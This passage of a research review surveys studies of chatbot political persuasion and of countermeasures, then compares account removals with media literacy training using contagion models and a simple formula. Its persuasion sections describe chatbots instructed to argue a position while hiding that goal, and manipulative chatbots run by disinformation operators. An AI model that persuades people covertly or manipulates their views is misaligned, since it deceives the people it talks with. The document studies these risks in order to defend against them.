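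In the debates described in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people argued with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people moved toward their opponent's view were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without it. The article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected their calculation error in *Author Correction* and reported that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The estimated difference is still large, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

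Other studies found little or no benefit from tailoring messages or holding a conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between GPT-4 messages tailored to a person and generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 in four ways to try to change 3,681 Americans' views on immigration or on politics in schools. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their background, argued with GPT-4 for six turns, or had a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. Most of these approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none did significantly better than the generic message. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial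 intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, presents this as a challenge to long-held theories, although the experiments date from May 2024.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation made AI much more persuasive, which seems to contradict Argyle and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations with GPT-4o 41 percent more persuasive than a written message. The same advantage would add only 1.0 to 1.6 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, which Argyle and colleagues could have missed because they could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. Their chatbot also imitated the way ordinary citizens argue and did not try to supply as many facts as possible.

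The two studies agree on personalization, since the 0.4-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. But the models in these experiments had only a person's demographic details and stated opinions. People who use the same chatbot every day may reveal much more to it, so personalization could have a larger effect on them.

### Why ordinary training fits badly

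Lateral reading involves looking up the outlet or author, and a chatbot has neither. The user can still search for each claim, but at one minute per claim, checking the 22 claims in a highly persuasive conversation would take more than twice as long as the average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. About 70 percent of the searches would confirm the chatbot's claim, which could make the user trust it more.

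True claims can also mislead by omission, as Rand points out in the Cornell release. A chatbot arguing against a new railway could correctly state the price, the expected delays and the cost overruns of three similar projects, and pass a fact-check without mentioning how many people would use it.

Prebunking against emotional language would probably help little, because the chatbots in the *Nature* experiments used emotional appeals less than evidence, and the appeals were less persuasive. Even recognizing a technique may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only if they also received an accuracy prompt. It adds that researchers have tested prebunking mostly on posts, articles and videos, so they don't know whether it works in a conversation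 that mixes helpful and manipulative replies.

Media literacy training mainly teaches people to tell true information from false, while political chatbots are used to change attitudes. Nobody can fact-check, for example, whether a country should spend more on defense. In most of the tests that Droog and colleagues reviewed, training did not measurably protect people's attitudes.

Resisting persuasion by a chatbot is not always good. Someone who changes their mind because they learned an important true fact from a chatbot is better informed.

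### Labels and recognizing AI

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this protects people. In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers picked 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found fairly strong effects. A control group saw no label, and a second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation.

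The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points in the control group and 13.1 points in the group with the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it gave them no new information, since 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the control group, knew they had talked with an AI.

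The result also casts doubt on teaching people to recognize AI-written text. Even someone who could recognize it perfectly would learn only what the label told these participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which labeling written political messages did not make them less persuasive, and dialogues worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Learning to recognize AI text could still help people spot networks of fake accounts.

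Images and video differ from written arguments because viewers often treat them as evidence that something happened. A fake video of an election official destroying ballots loses most of its persuasive power once viewers know a computer made it, while an argument about taxes is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results don't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post. Their experiment did not involve images or video, or train anyone to recognize AI-made material.

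### Warnings about what the chatbot wants

A third group in the same experiment saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so they had not simply lost interest.

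Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with the theory that people resist persuasion when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. This resistance doesn't require people to know which claims are false, so it can work against a chatbot whose claims are mostly true. But a propagandist has no reason to disclose such instructions. Regulators could require political campaigns to disclose them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. But covert foreign operations would ignore the rule.

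A general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's initial position. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group read the warning just before the conversation.

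Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent, or 46 percent for the general warning alone. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this did not add significantly to the protection. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between topics, or between factual and emotional arguments.

"About half" is less certain than it sounds. When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points instead of percentages, the average shift was 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced it by 2.1 points, or a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the size of the shift varied greatly between topics. However, part of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warning prevented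 more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

Both teams gave the warning immediately before the conversation and measured opinions right after it, so they did not test whether a lesson in school would still help months later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that warnings may become less effective as people get used to them. Since the tips and lessons in most earlier trials lost their effect within weeks, a warning would probably have to appear whenever someone starts a political conversation with a chatbot. The company running the chatbot could easily show one, but a disinformation operator using its own model would not.

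People can be persuaded even when they know about the attempt. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the election experiments, notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Canadian and Polish voters still moved by about 10 points.

### When warnings weaken true information

The same warning could also stop people from learning something true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told GPT-4.1 to be truthful and had it correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, when people first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased against their party and saw a photograph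 linking OpenAI's chief executive to a politician from the other side.

Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34 percent of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw one. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the warning argued back more. They also trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

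These results resemble the imaginary course that made people warier without improving their judgment. Suppose a person has 20 conversations about politics with chatbots in a year, and one of those conversations is manipulative. A warning that reduced the effect of every conversation by a quarter would weaken the 19 honest ones as well as the manipulative one. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm the manipulative conversation does.

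Orchinik and Rand's warning may do less damage, because it did not accuse the chatbot of favoring a party. The warning lowered trust in AI by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. But they did not test it on a chatbot giving accurate corrections, and they leave persuasion for good purposes to future research.

### Teaching people how language models work

Longer lessons might have more lasting effects than warnings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces *LLMimic*, a game in which players take the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then choose the answers that earn a higher reward. The game also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade.

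Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to a charity, tried to get money out of them by any means, or recommended certain hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower among those who had played the game. If half of the video group were persuaded, for example, about 37 percent of the players would have been.

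The true effect could be much larger or smaller, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 65 percent lower odds. The players were less likely to be persuaded in all three situations, so the game may have made some of them refuse a genuine charity. But players who paid gave more to the charity than people in the other group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 compared with $61). These averages come from small groups, but they suggest the game did more than make people suspicious.

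Fan and colleagues did not test political persuasion, and participants used the chatbot in the same session as the lesson. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) also argues that people should experience AI's failures for themselves instead of only reading about them, but does not test this kind of teaching.

### AI assistants as a defense

People could also use one AI system to check another. Software can check claims much faster than a person can, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it to rate 466,769 of them. But removing false claims might not make a chatbot much less persuasive. A highly persuasive conversation contained about 6.6 false claims. At 0.3 points per claim, removing them would reduce the 16-point shift in opinion by about 2 points. This rough estimate assumes that the claims cause the persuasion and all count equally. The effect could be larger if users stopped trusting a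 chatbot after seeing several of its claims marked false.

An assistant could help more by supplying what the other chatbot left out. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that AI can correct mistaken beliefs, but nobody in the experiment was arguing for those beliefs at the same time. Facts also seem to matter, since in research described in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but not when it had to argue without counterevidence.

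However, the assistant would have to be present each time, because the same paper found that talking with AI about misinformation did not give people lasting skill at recognizing it. The timing of its warnings would also matter. *AI Watchdog*, which proposes software agents that detect manipulation during a conversation, cites brain-imaging research showing that people are more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts them during a task.

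People also need to trust such an assistant. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusations of party bias made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions. A campaign that teaches people to distrust AI in general could therefore put them off a tool that would help them. Orchinik and Rand's more neutral warning seems more compatible with using an assistant.

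## The two strategies compared in one model

Studies of removals mostly count links and retweets, while studies of training mostly count survey answers, so their results have no common scale. A platform would have to try both strategies on millions of users to compare them directly. Researchers have instead simulated them with models adapted from the study of epidemics.

### A contagion model of the 2020 election

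In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues treated a false story like an infection. Everyone who posts about the story exposes their followers to it, and some of those followers then post about it too. The researchers built and used the model in four steps:

1. They collected 1.04 billion posts about the US election, dated September 1 to December 15, 2020. Analysts who monitored the election as it happened had identified 430 false or misleading stories, and search terms for these stories picked out 23 million posts.
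2. They looked for events, periods when posts about a story rose quickly and then died down. They found 544 and kept the 454 that the model could reproduce, which contained about 10.5 million posts.
3. They divided each event into five-minute steps and estimated how well the audience of recent posts predicted the number of new ones.
4. They simulated all the events 500 times, with and without each countermeasure, and added up the posts.

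Two equations describe how an event develops:

posts(t) = exp(α + β × v(t−1))

v(t) = v(t−1) × δe^(−λt) + log(total followers of everyone who posted at t−1)

Here v is the story's visibility, α is how much people would discuss it regardless of its visibility, and β is how strongly visibility leads to new posts. Visibility fades at a rate set by δ and λ. The model uses the follower counts of the accounts that actually posted at each moment, so it reflects that large accounts tend to join early. It doesn't map who follows whom, because Twitter's ranking software hid which connections mattered.

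Without countermeasures, the simulations produced 10.8 million posts, compared with about 10.4 million in reality. This shows that the model can reproduce the events the researchers fitted it to, but not that it correctly predicts the effect of a ban.

The table shows how much each measure reduced the total number of posts, including retweets, replies and quote tweets. According to the model, each true value has an 89 percent chance of lying in its interval.

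| Measure | Fall in posts | 89 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's sharing falls by 5% | 15.2% | 3.0 to 24.3% |
| Everyone's sharing falls by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1 to 33.5% |
| Everyone's sharing falls by 20% | 40.3% | 34.0 to 45.1% |
| Removal of 1,504 accounts | 30% | 10.2 to 22.7% |
| Three-strikes rule for verified accounts | 12.7% | 2.3 to 23.0% |
| Modest mix of measures | 53.3% | 48.2 to 58.2% |

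The first three rows represent any measure that makes people share less misinformation, such as accuracy prompts or media literacy training. The 1,504 accounts are those whose posts the researchers could no longer retrieve in late January 2021, after Twitter's mass removal. Some owners may have deleted their accounts themselves.

The 30 percent figure for these removals lies outside its own interval, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The article says the removals did about as much as a 10 percent cut in everyone's sharing, which fits 30 percent. If the interval is right, they did about as much as a 5 percent cut.

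Under the three-strikes rule, Twitter would remove an account once it posted about three separate false stories. Retweets count as strikes, because otherwise a large account could avoid the rule by retweeting posts from small, disposable accounts. When the researchers selected accounts by follower count instead of verification, the rule had a pronounced effect only if it covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that removals would have to affect tens of thousands of users to be effective.

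The modest mix combines a 10 percent cut in everyone's sharing with the 1,504 removals and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. It also slows the spread of 5 percent of the content after two hours and deletes a fifth of that content after four. Multiplying the separate effects of the 10 percent cut, the removals and the rule for verified accounts gives a fall of between 46 and 55 percent, depending on which figure for the removals is right. The simulated 53.3 percent is in this range, so the measures seem to work almost independently, with each preventing a share of what the others leave.

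The model probably favors removals in one respect, because it doesn't account for other users filling the gap that a removed account leaves. It also counts posts instead of exposures, and it counts a reply that calls a story false the same as one that repeats it. The researchers left out some of the most prominent false stories of the election, the claims about the voting machine maker Dominion, because people discussed them heavily for long periods.

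### Why a small fall in sharing can have a large effect

In the model, a 10 percent cut in sharing prevents 26 percent of posts, because when someone doesn't make a post, the posts it would have led to aren't made either. A simpler calculation, not from the article, shows why. Suppose each post leads to R further posts on average. One original post then produces 1/(1 − R) posts in total, counting itself. If R is 0.78, the total is about 4.5. If everyone shares 10 percent less, R falls to 0.70 and the total to about 3.4, which is 26 percent lower.

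With the same R, cuts of 5 and 20 percent lower the total by 15 and 41 percent, close to the 15.2 and 40.3 percent in the table. The percentage fall in the total is therefore up to three times the size of the cut, but this multiple shrinks as the cut grows.

However, a 10 percent cut across a platform is much more than any trial has achieved. Lin and Pennycook's accuracy prompts on Twitter reduced sharing of low-quality content by 3.7 percent among people who had recently shared it, and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 percent across all four trials. If everyone reacted like this, with an R of 0.78, these effects would become falls of 12 and 3 percent.

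Resharing may also matter less than this model implies. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) followed 139 popular news articles on Twitter in the winter of 2019–20. Fact-checkers rated 37 of them false or misleading. The researchers used the sharers' follower lists to estimate who could have seen each article. They also asked about 90 Americans per article whether it was true, and used the answers to estimate how many Twitter users of each political leaning would believe it. The false articles had 16.5 million potential exposures, of which 5.8 million involved people likely to believe them.

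The researchers then simulated several countermeasures. Making people 75 percent less likely to retweet a false article reduced exposure among likely believers by at most 16.5 percent, partly because large accounts often posted the link first, so many people saw it even if nobody retweeted it. This result corresponds to an R of only about 0.21 in the simple calculation above.

The two studies measure different things, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues count posts and Tokita and colleagues count each person only once. But the gap also suggests that reducing reshares makes little difference when a celebrity or a large outlet starts a story, and much more when the story spreads through long chains of ordinary users, as misinformation did on Facebook in 2020.

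On average, a false article reached half of its likely believers within three hours. In the simulations, making posts with the article 75 percent less visible cut their exposure by 60 percent or more if the reduction began within an hour, but by 25 percent or less if it began after ten hours. Measures that wait for a fact-check therefore lose much of their value. Removing heavy sharers and training readers both avoid this problem because they are already in place when a new story appears.

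### Training a few people instead of everyone

Media literacy training can go to selected people instead of everyone. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) studies which people a platform should prebunk if it can reach only a few. In the model, each person who receives a false story either believes it and passes it on, or recognizes it as false and passes on a correction. Prebunking lowers the chance of believing the story. For example, a lesson of average strength would lower a 60 percent chance to 30 percent.

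The researchers ran the model on two networks of Twitter users who had shared news articles, with about 31,000 and 76,000 members. They estimated how gullible each user was from the proportion of the user's shared articles that were fake. Then they chose up to 200 people to prebunk, less than 1 percent of either network. Choosing them at random did almost nothing, and choosing the most gullible or the best connected helped a little. The best method was to choose people who were both likely to receive the story and likely to believe it.

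Finding the best group in a large network would take too much computing power, so Furutani and colleagues used a faster approximation. It still worked well when they knew only the average strength of the lesson, but large errors in estimates of people's gullibility made it less effective. A platform would therefore need good records of what people had shared, much as it does to find heavy sharers.

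The researchers also compared prebunking with blocking people and with spreading corrections. Blocking worked best, and corrections matched it only if they started at once. Prebunking was weaker because prebunked people may still believe the story and share it, which blocked people can't do. The researchers assumed that prebunking halved belief on average, much more than most trials of training have found. They also assumed that people who see through a story always pass on a correction, and that anyone who sees the correction first believes it. These assumptions favor prebunking, so its weaker result is fairly strong evidence that blocking the same number of people reduces spread more.

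Puri, Hassler and colleagues (2024), in *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling*, simulated both strategies on a copy of a real network. They modeled about 10,000 X users connected with people who had shared a vaccine conspiracy theory that drew about 600 retweets in May 2021. They used machine learning to estimate how likely each user was to retweet a post, based on its text and what the user had shared before.

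The researchers simulated the spread of the conspiracy post and ranked users by how many others they led to share it. They then repeated the simulation with up to 1,000 of the top users blocked, and the spread dropped steeply as they blocked more. In a separate test, they simulated training only the community that had spread the post most, one of nine in the network. Based on randomized trials, they assumed that training lowered the chance that members passed the post on by about 20 percent. The post spread less as more of the community was trained.

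Both tests give an optimistic estimate of targeting, because the researchers chose the users and the community using a simulation of the same post. A real platform would have to choose before it knew which post would spread. The model was also much better at predicting whose posts would spread than which of a single user's posts would. Puri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real spread across all users, but the correlation was close to zero among posts by the user who wrote the conspiracy post. This suggests that a platform may find it easier to predict who will spread misinformation than which story will spread.

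Riazi and Livan's *Who should fight the spread of fake news?* (2024) points in a similar direction with a more abstract model. It simulates 100 people who receive evidence about the truth, talk with their neighbors and may also listen to sources of misinformation. Silencing these sources returned the group's belief in the truth to the level it would have reached without them. Telling people the truth in advance had no lasting effect once the misinformation began. Showing them weakened misinformation in advance helped more, especially when few people spread actual misinformation.

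However, the removal result follows largely from the model's design, because the simulated people keep receiving truthful evidence and nobody replaces the silenced sources. Riazi and Livan call their measures a caricature of the real ones.

### A formula for comparing the two

These models show that both strategies can work, but each fixes the strength of training and the role of heavy sharers in its own way. A short formula makes it easier to see which numbers decide the comparison. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. It uses four inputs:

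- **s** is the share of exposures to misinformation that come through heavy sharers.
- **r** is the part of those exposures that removing heavy sharers prevents for good, after other users have filled some of the gap.
- **c** is the share of people who have received training.
- **e** is the proportional fall in the effect of misinformation on a trained person.

Removing heavy sharers prevents a fraction sr of the total effect, and training the public prevents a fraction ce. If both are done, training reduces only the effect that remains after the removals, so together they prevent a fraction 1 − (1 − sr)(1 − ce).

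For open reposting on a platform like Twitter, with s = 0.24, r = 0.8, c = 0.3 and e = 0.1, removal prevents 0.24 × 0.8 = 19.2 percent of the effect, and training prevents 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent. Together they prevent 1 − (0.808 × 0.97) = 21.6 percent.

Heavy sharers matter in private conversations with AI only when someone finds a manipulative chatbot through a link they posted. If s is 0.02 and the other inputs stay the same, removal prevents 1.6 percent of the effect and training still prevents 3 percent. Together they prevent 4.6 percent.

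Only one of these inputs comes close to being a measurement:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| s, open reposting | 0.24 | Measured in the 2020 voter panel, but only for followers of heavy sharers |
| s, private AI conversations | 0.02 | Assumed |
| r | 0.8 | Assumed, based on a simulation in which other users' resharing canceled about a fifth of the benefit |
| c | 0.3 | Assumed; 9 percent of people in a 2021 survey of 11 European countries had had such training |
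| e | 0.1 | Assumed; trials have found both larger and smaller effects |

The value of r could be too high, because Broniatowski and colleagues found that vaccine skeptics' share of tweets grew despite Twitter's removals. It could also be too low, at least for a time, because followers of the accounts removed in January 2021 posted less misinformation too.

The value of e is probably high for a lasting effect on behavior. The Facebook tips lowered Americans' belief in false headlines by about a quarter at first, but more than half of that effect faded within weeks. *It's the algorithm*, a paper on a field study with the search engine DuckDuckGo, reports that earlier field trials of measures that inform people found small or insignificant effects on behavior.

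### The break-even point

The two strategies prevent the same amount when sr = ce, so the break-even value of s is ce/r. With the values above, it is 0.03 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0375. Removing heavy sharers therefore prevents more than training only if they account for more than about 4 percent of exposures. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the reach and strength of training, with r held at 0.8.

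| Share of people trained | Fall in effect among them | Break-even share of exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7%, as in the Twitter prompt trials | 1.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.75% |
| 30% | 25%, as just after the Facebook tips | 9.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 25% | 31.3% |

If s is 0.24, training can prevent more of the effect than removal only if it reaches nearly everyone and continues to work about as well as the Facebook tips did on the first day. Removal could work much worse than assumed and still be better than training. In the simulation behind r, one measure of low-quality resharing fell by 11 percent instead of the predicted 36, which would make r about 0.3. Removal would then prevent 7 percent of the effect, still more than twice as much as training. For training to be better, other users would have to replace more than 87 percent of the exposures that removal prevents.

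The weak point is s, the share of available fake news that heavy sharers supply. In the 2020 voter panel, heavy sharers supplied 24.4 percent of the fake news available to their average follower, but only 5.2 percent of the panel followed any of them. If these followers received about as much political news as everyone else, the panel's heavy sharers supplied about 3 percent of the fake news available to the whole panel, just below the break-even point of 3.75 percent.

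The real figure was probably much higher, because people could also follow heavy sharers outside the panel. But it could be lower than 24 percent, and the published data aren't enough to tell.

The result also depends on what counts as misinformation. Low-credibility sites drew only 5.1 percent of the views of vaccine links on Facebook in early 2021. If heavy sharers had supplied all of those views and none of the others, removing those sharers would have prevented 4.1 percent of exposures to vaccine links, barely more than training would have. Training might also help with the true but misleading stories that caused most of the estimated harm.

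AI could raise or lower s, which falls if operators spread their posts over many light accounts and rises if they rely on heavy sharers to pass the posts on.

In private AI conversations, e may be a more important unknown than s. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the change in people's opinions by a quarter or by about half, depending on the calculation. If people saw it before 30 percent of manipulative conversations, it would prevent about 7.5 to 15 percent of the total change in opinions. However, only companies that cooperate would show the warning.

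### What resharing does to the comparison

The formula's largest omission is the feedback from resharing. The formula treats each exposure as separate, but people who don't see or don't believe a post also don't pass it on.

The earlier calculation with R can add this feedback. Removing heavy sharers takes away some of the first posts and some of the reposts at every later stage. Training lowers the chance of a repost at every stage, and also lowers the effect on people who see the story. If both effects of training have the same size, the two strategies follow the same equation, where m stands for sr or ce:

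share of the effect that remains = (1 − m)(1 − R) ÷ (1 − (1 − m)R)

The table uses the inputs for open reposting. The column for R = 0 gives the results of the simple formula.

| Share of the effect prevented | R = 0 | R = 0.21, implied by Tokita and colleagues | R = 0.78, implied by Bak-Coleman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing heavy sharers | 19.2% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Training | 3.0% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
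| Both | 21.6% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

Strong feedback multiplies the benefit of training by four and that of removals by less than three, so the simple formula underestimates training more than removals. But the break-even point stays at 3.75 percent, because a given value of m produces the same result under either strategy, so feedback doesn't change which one is better.

This conclusion assumes that training lowers sharing as much as it lowers belief. If trained people believe false stories less but share them as often as before, as some trials suggest, training gains nothing from the feedback. At an R of 0.78, training would then prevent 3 percent of the effect, and removals would prevent 52 percent.

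The equation also does not allow for people seeing the same story from several accounts. With an R of 0.21, it predicts that making all posts with a false article 25 percent less visible would lower exposure by 30 percent. Tokita and colleagues' simulation, which counts each person once, gave a reduction of 21.7 percent. People who miss a story from one account often see it from another, so the figures for removing heavy sharers are probably somewhat too high as well.

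### What else the formula leaves out

Formulas of this kind face a more general objection. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* argues that nobody can predict how a complex system will behave by multiplying the effects of its parts, because people react to one another over time, and recommends simulating the individuals instead. The removals of January 2021 support this argument, since both the followers of the removed accounts and related communities changed their behavior afterwards. But simulations also depend on assumptions, and according to *If It Looks Like a User*, researchers rarely check them against the results of real interventions. A formula with four inputs at least makes its assumptions easy to see and change.

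The formula also leaves out the large differences in how much misinformation people receive. It assumes that the 30 percent of people with training receive 30 percent of the misinformation. In the 2016 Twitter study, 1 percent of the panel received 80 percent of the fake news. If training reached 30 percent of the public but none of that 1 percent, the trained people would receive only about 6 percent of the fake news, and training would prevent 0.6 percent of the effect instead of 3 percent. If training reached only that 1 percent and worked equally well on them, it would prevent 8 percent.

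But the people who receive the most misinformation may be the hardest to train. Tokita and colleagues found that users likely to believe false articles tended to have more extreme political views than others who saw the same articles, and Badrinathan's training backfired among supporters of India's governing party. If e were 0.02 for the 1 percent, training them would prevent only 1.6 percent of the effect.

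The same finding about believers suggests that s should be larger when it measures belief instead of exposure. In the 2020 voter panel, the followers of heavy sharers received more fake news than other people. If they are also more likely to believe it, heavy sharers cause a larger share of the harm than of the exposures. But these followers may already believe most of what heavy sharers post, in which case one more exposure changes little.

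Finally, the formula counts only the misinformation that each strategy prevents, not the other posts that disappear when a platform removes an account. A milder measure can keep most of the benefit. If a platform made heavy sharers' posts 75 percent less visible instead of removing the accounts, and other users again filled a fifth of the gap, it would prevent about 14 percent of the effect in open reposting, compared with 19 percent for removal. That is almost five times as much as training would prevent.
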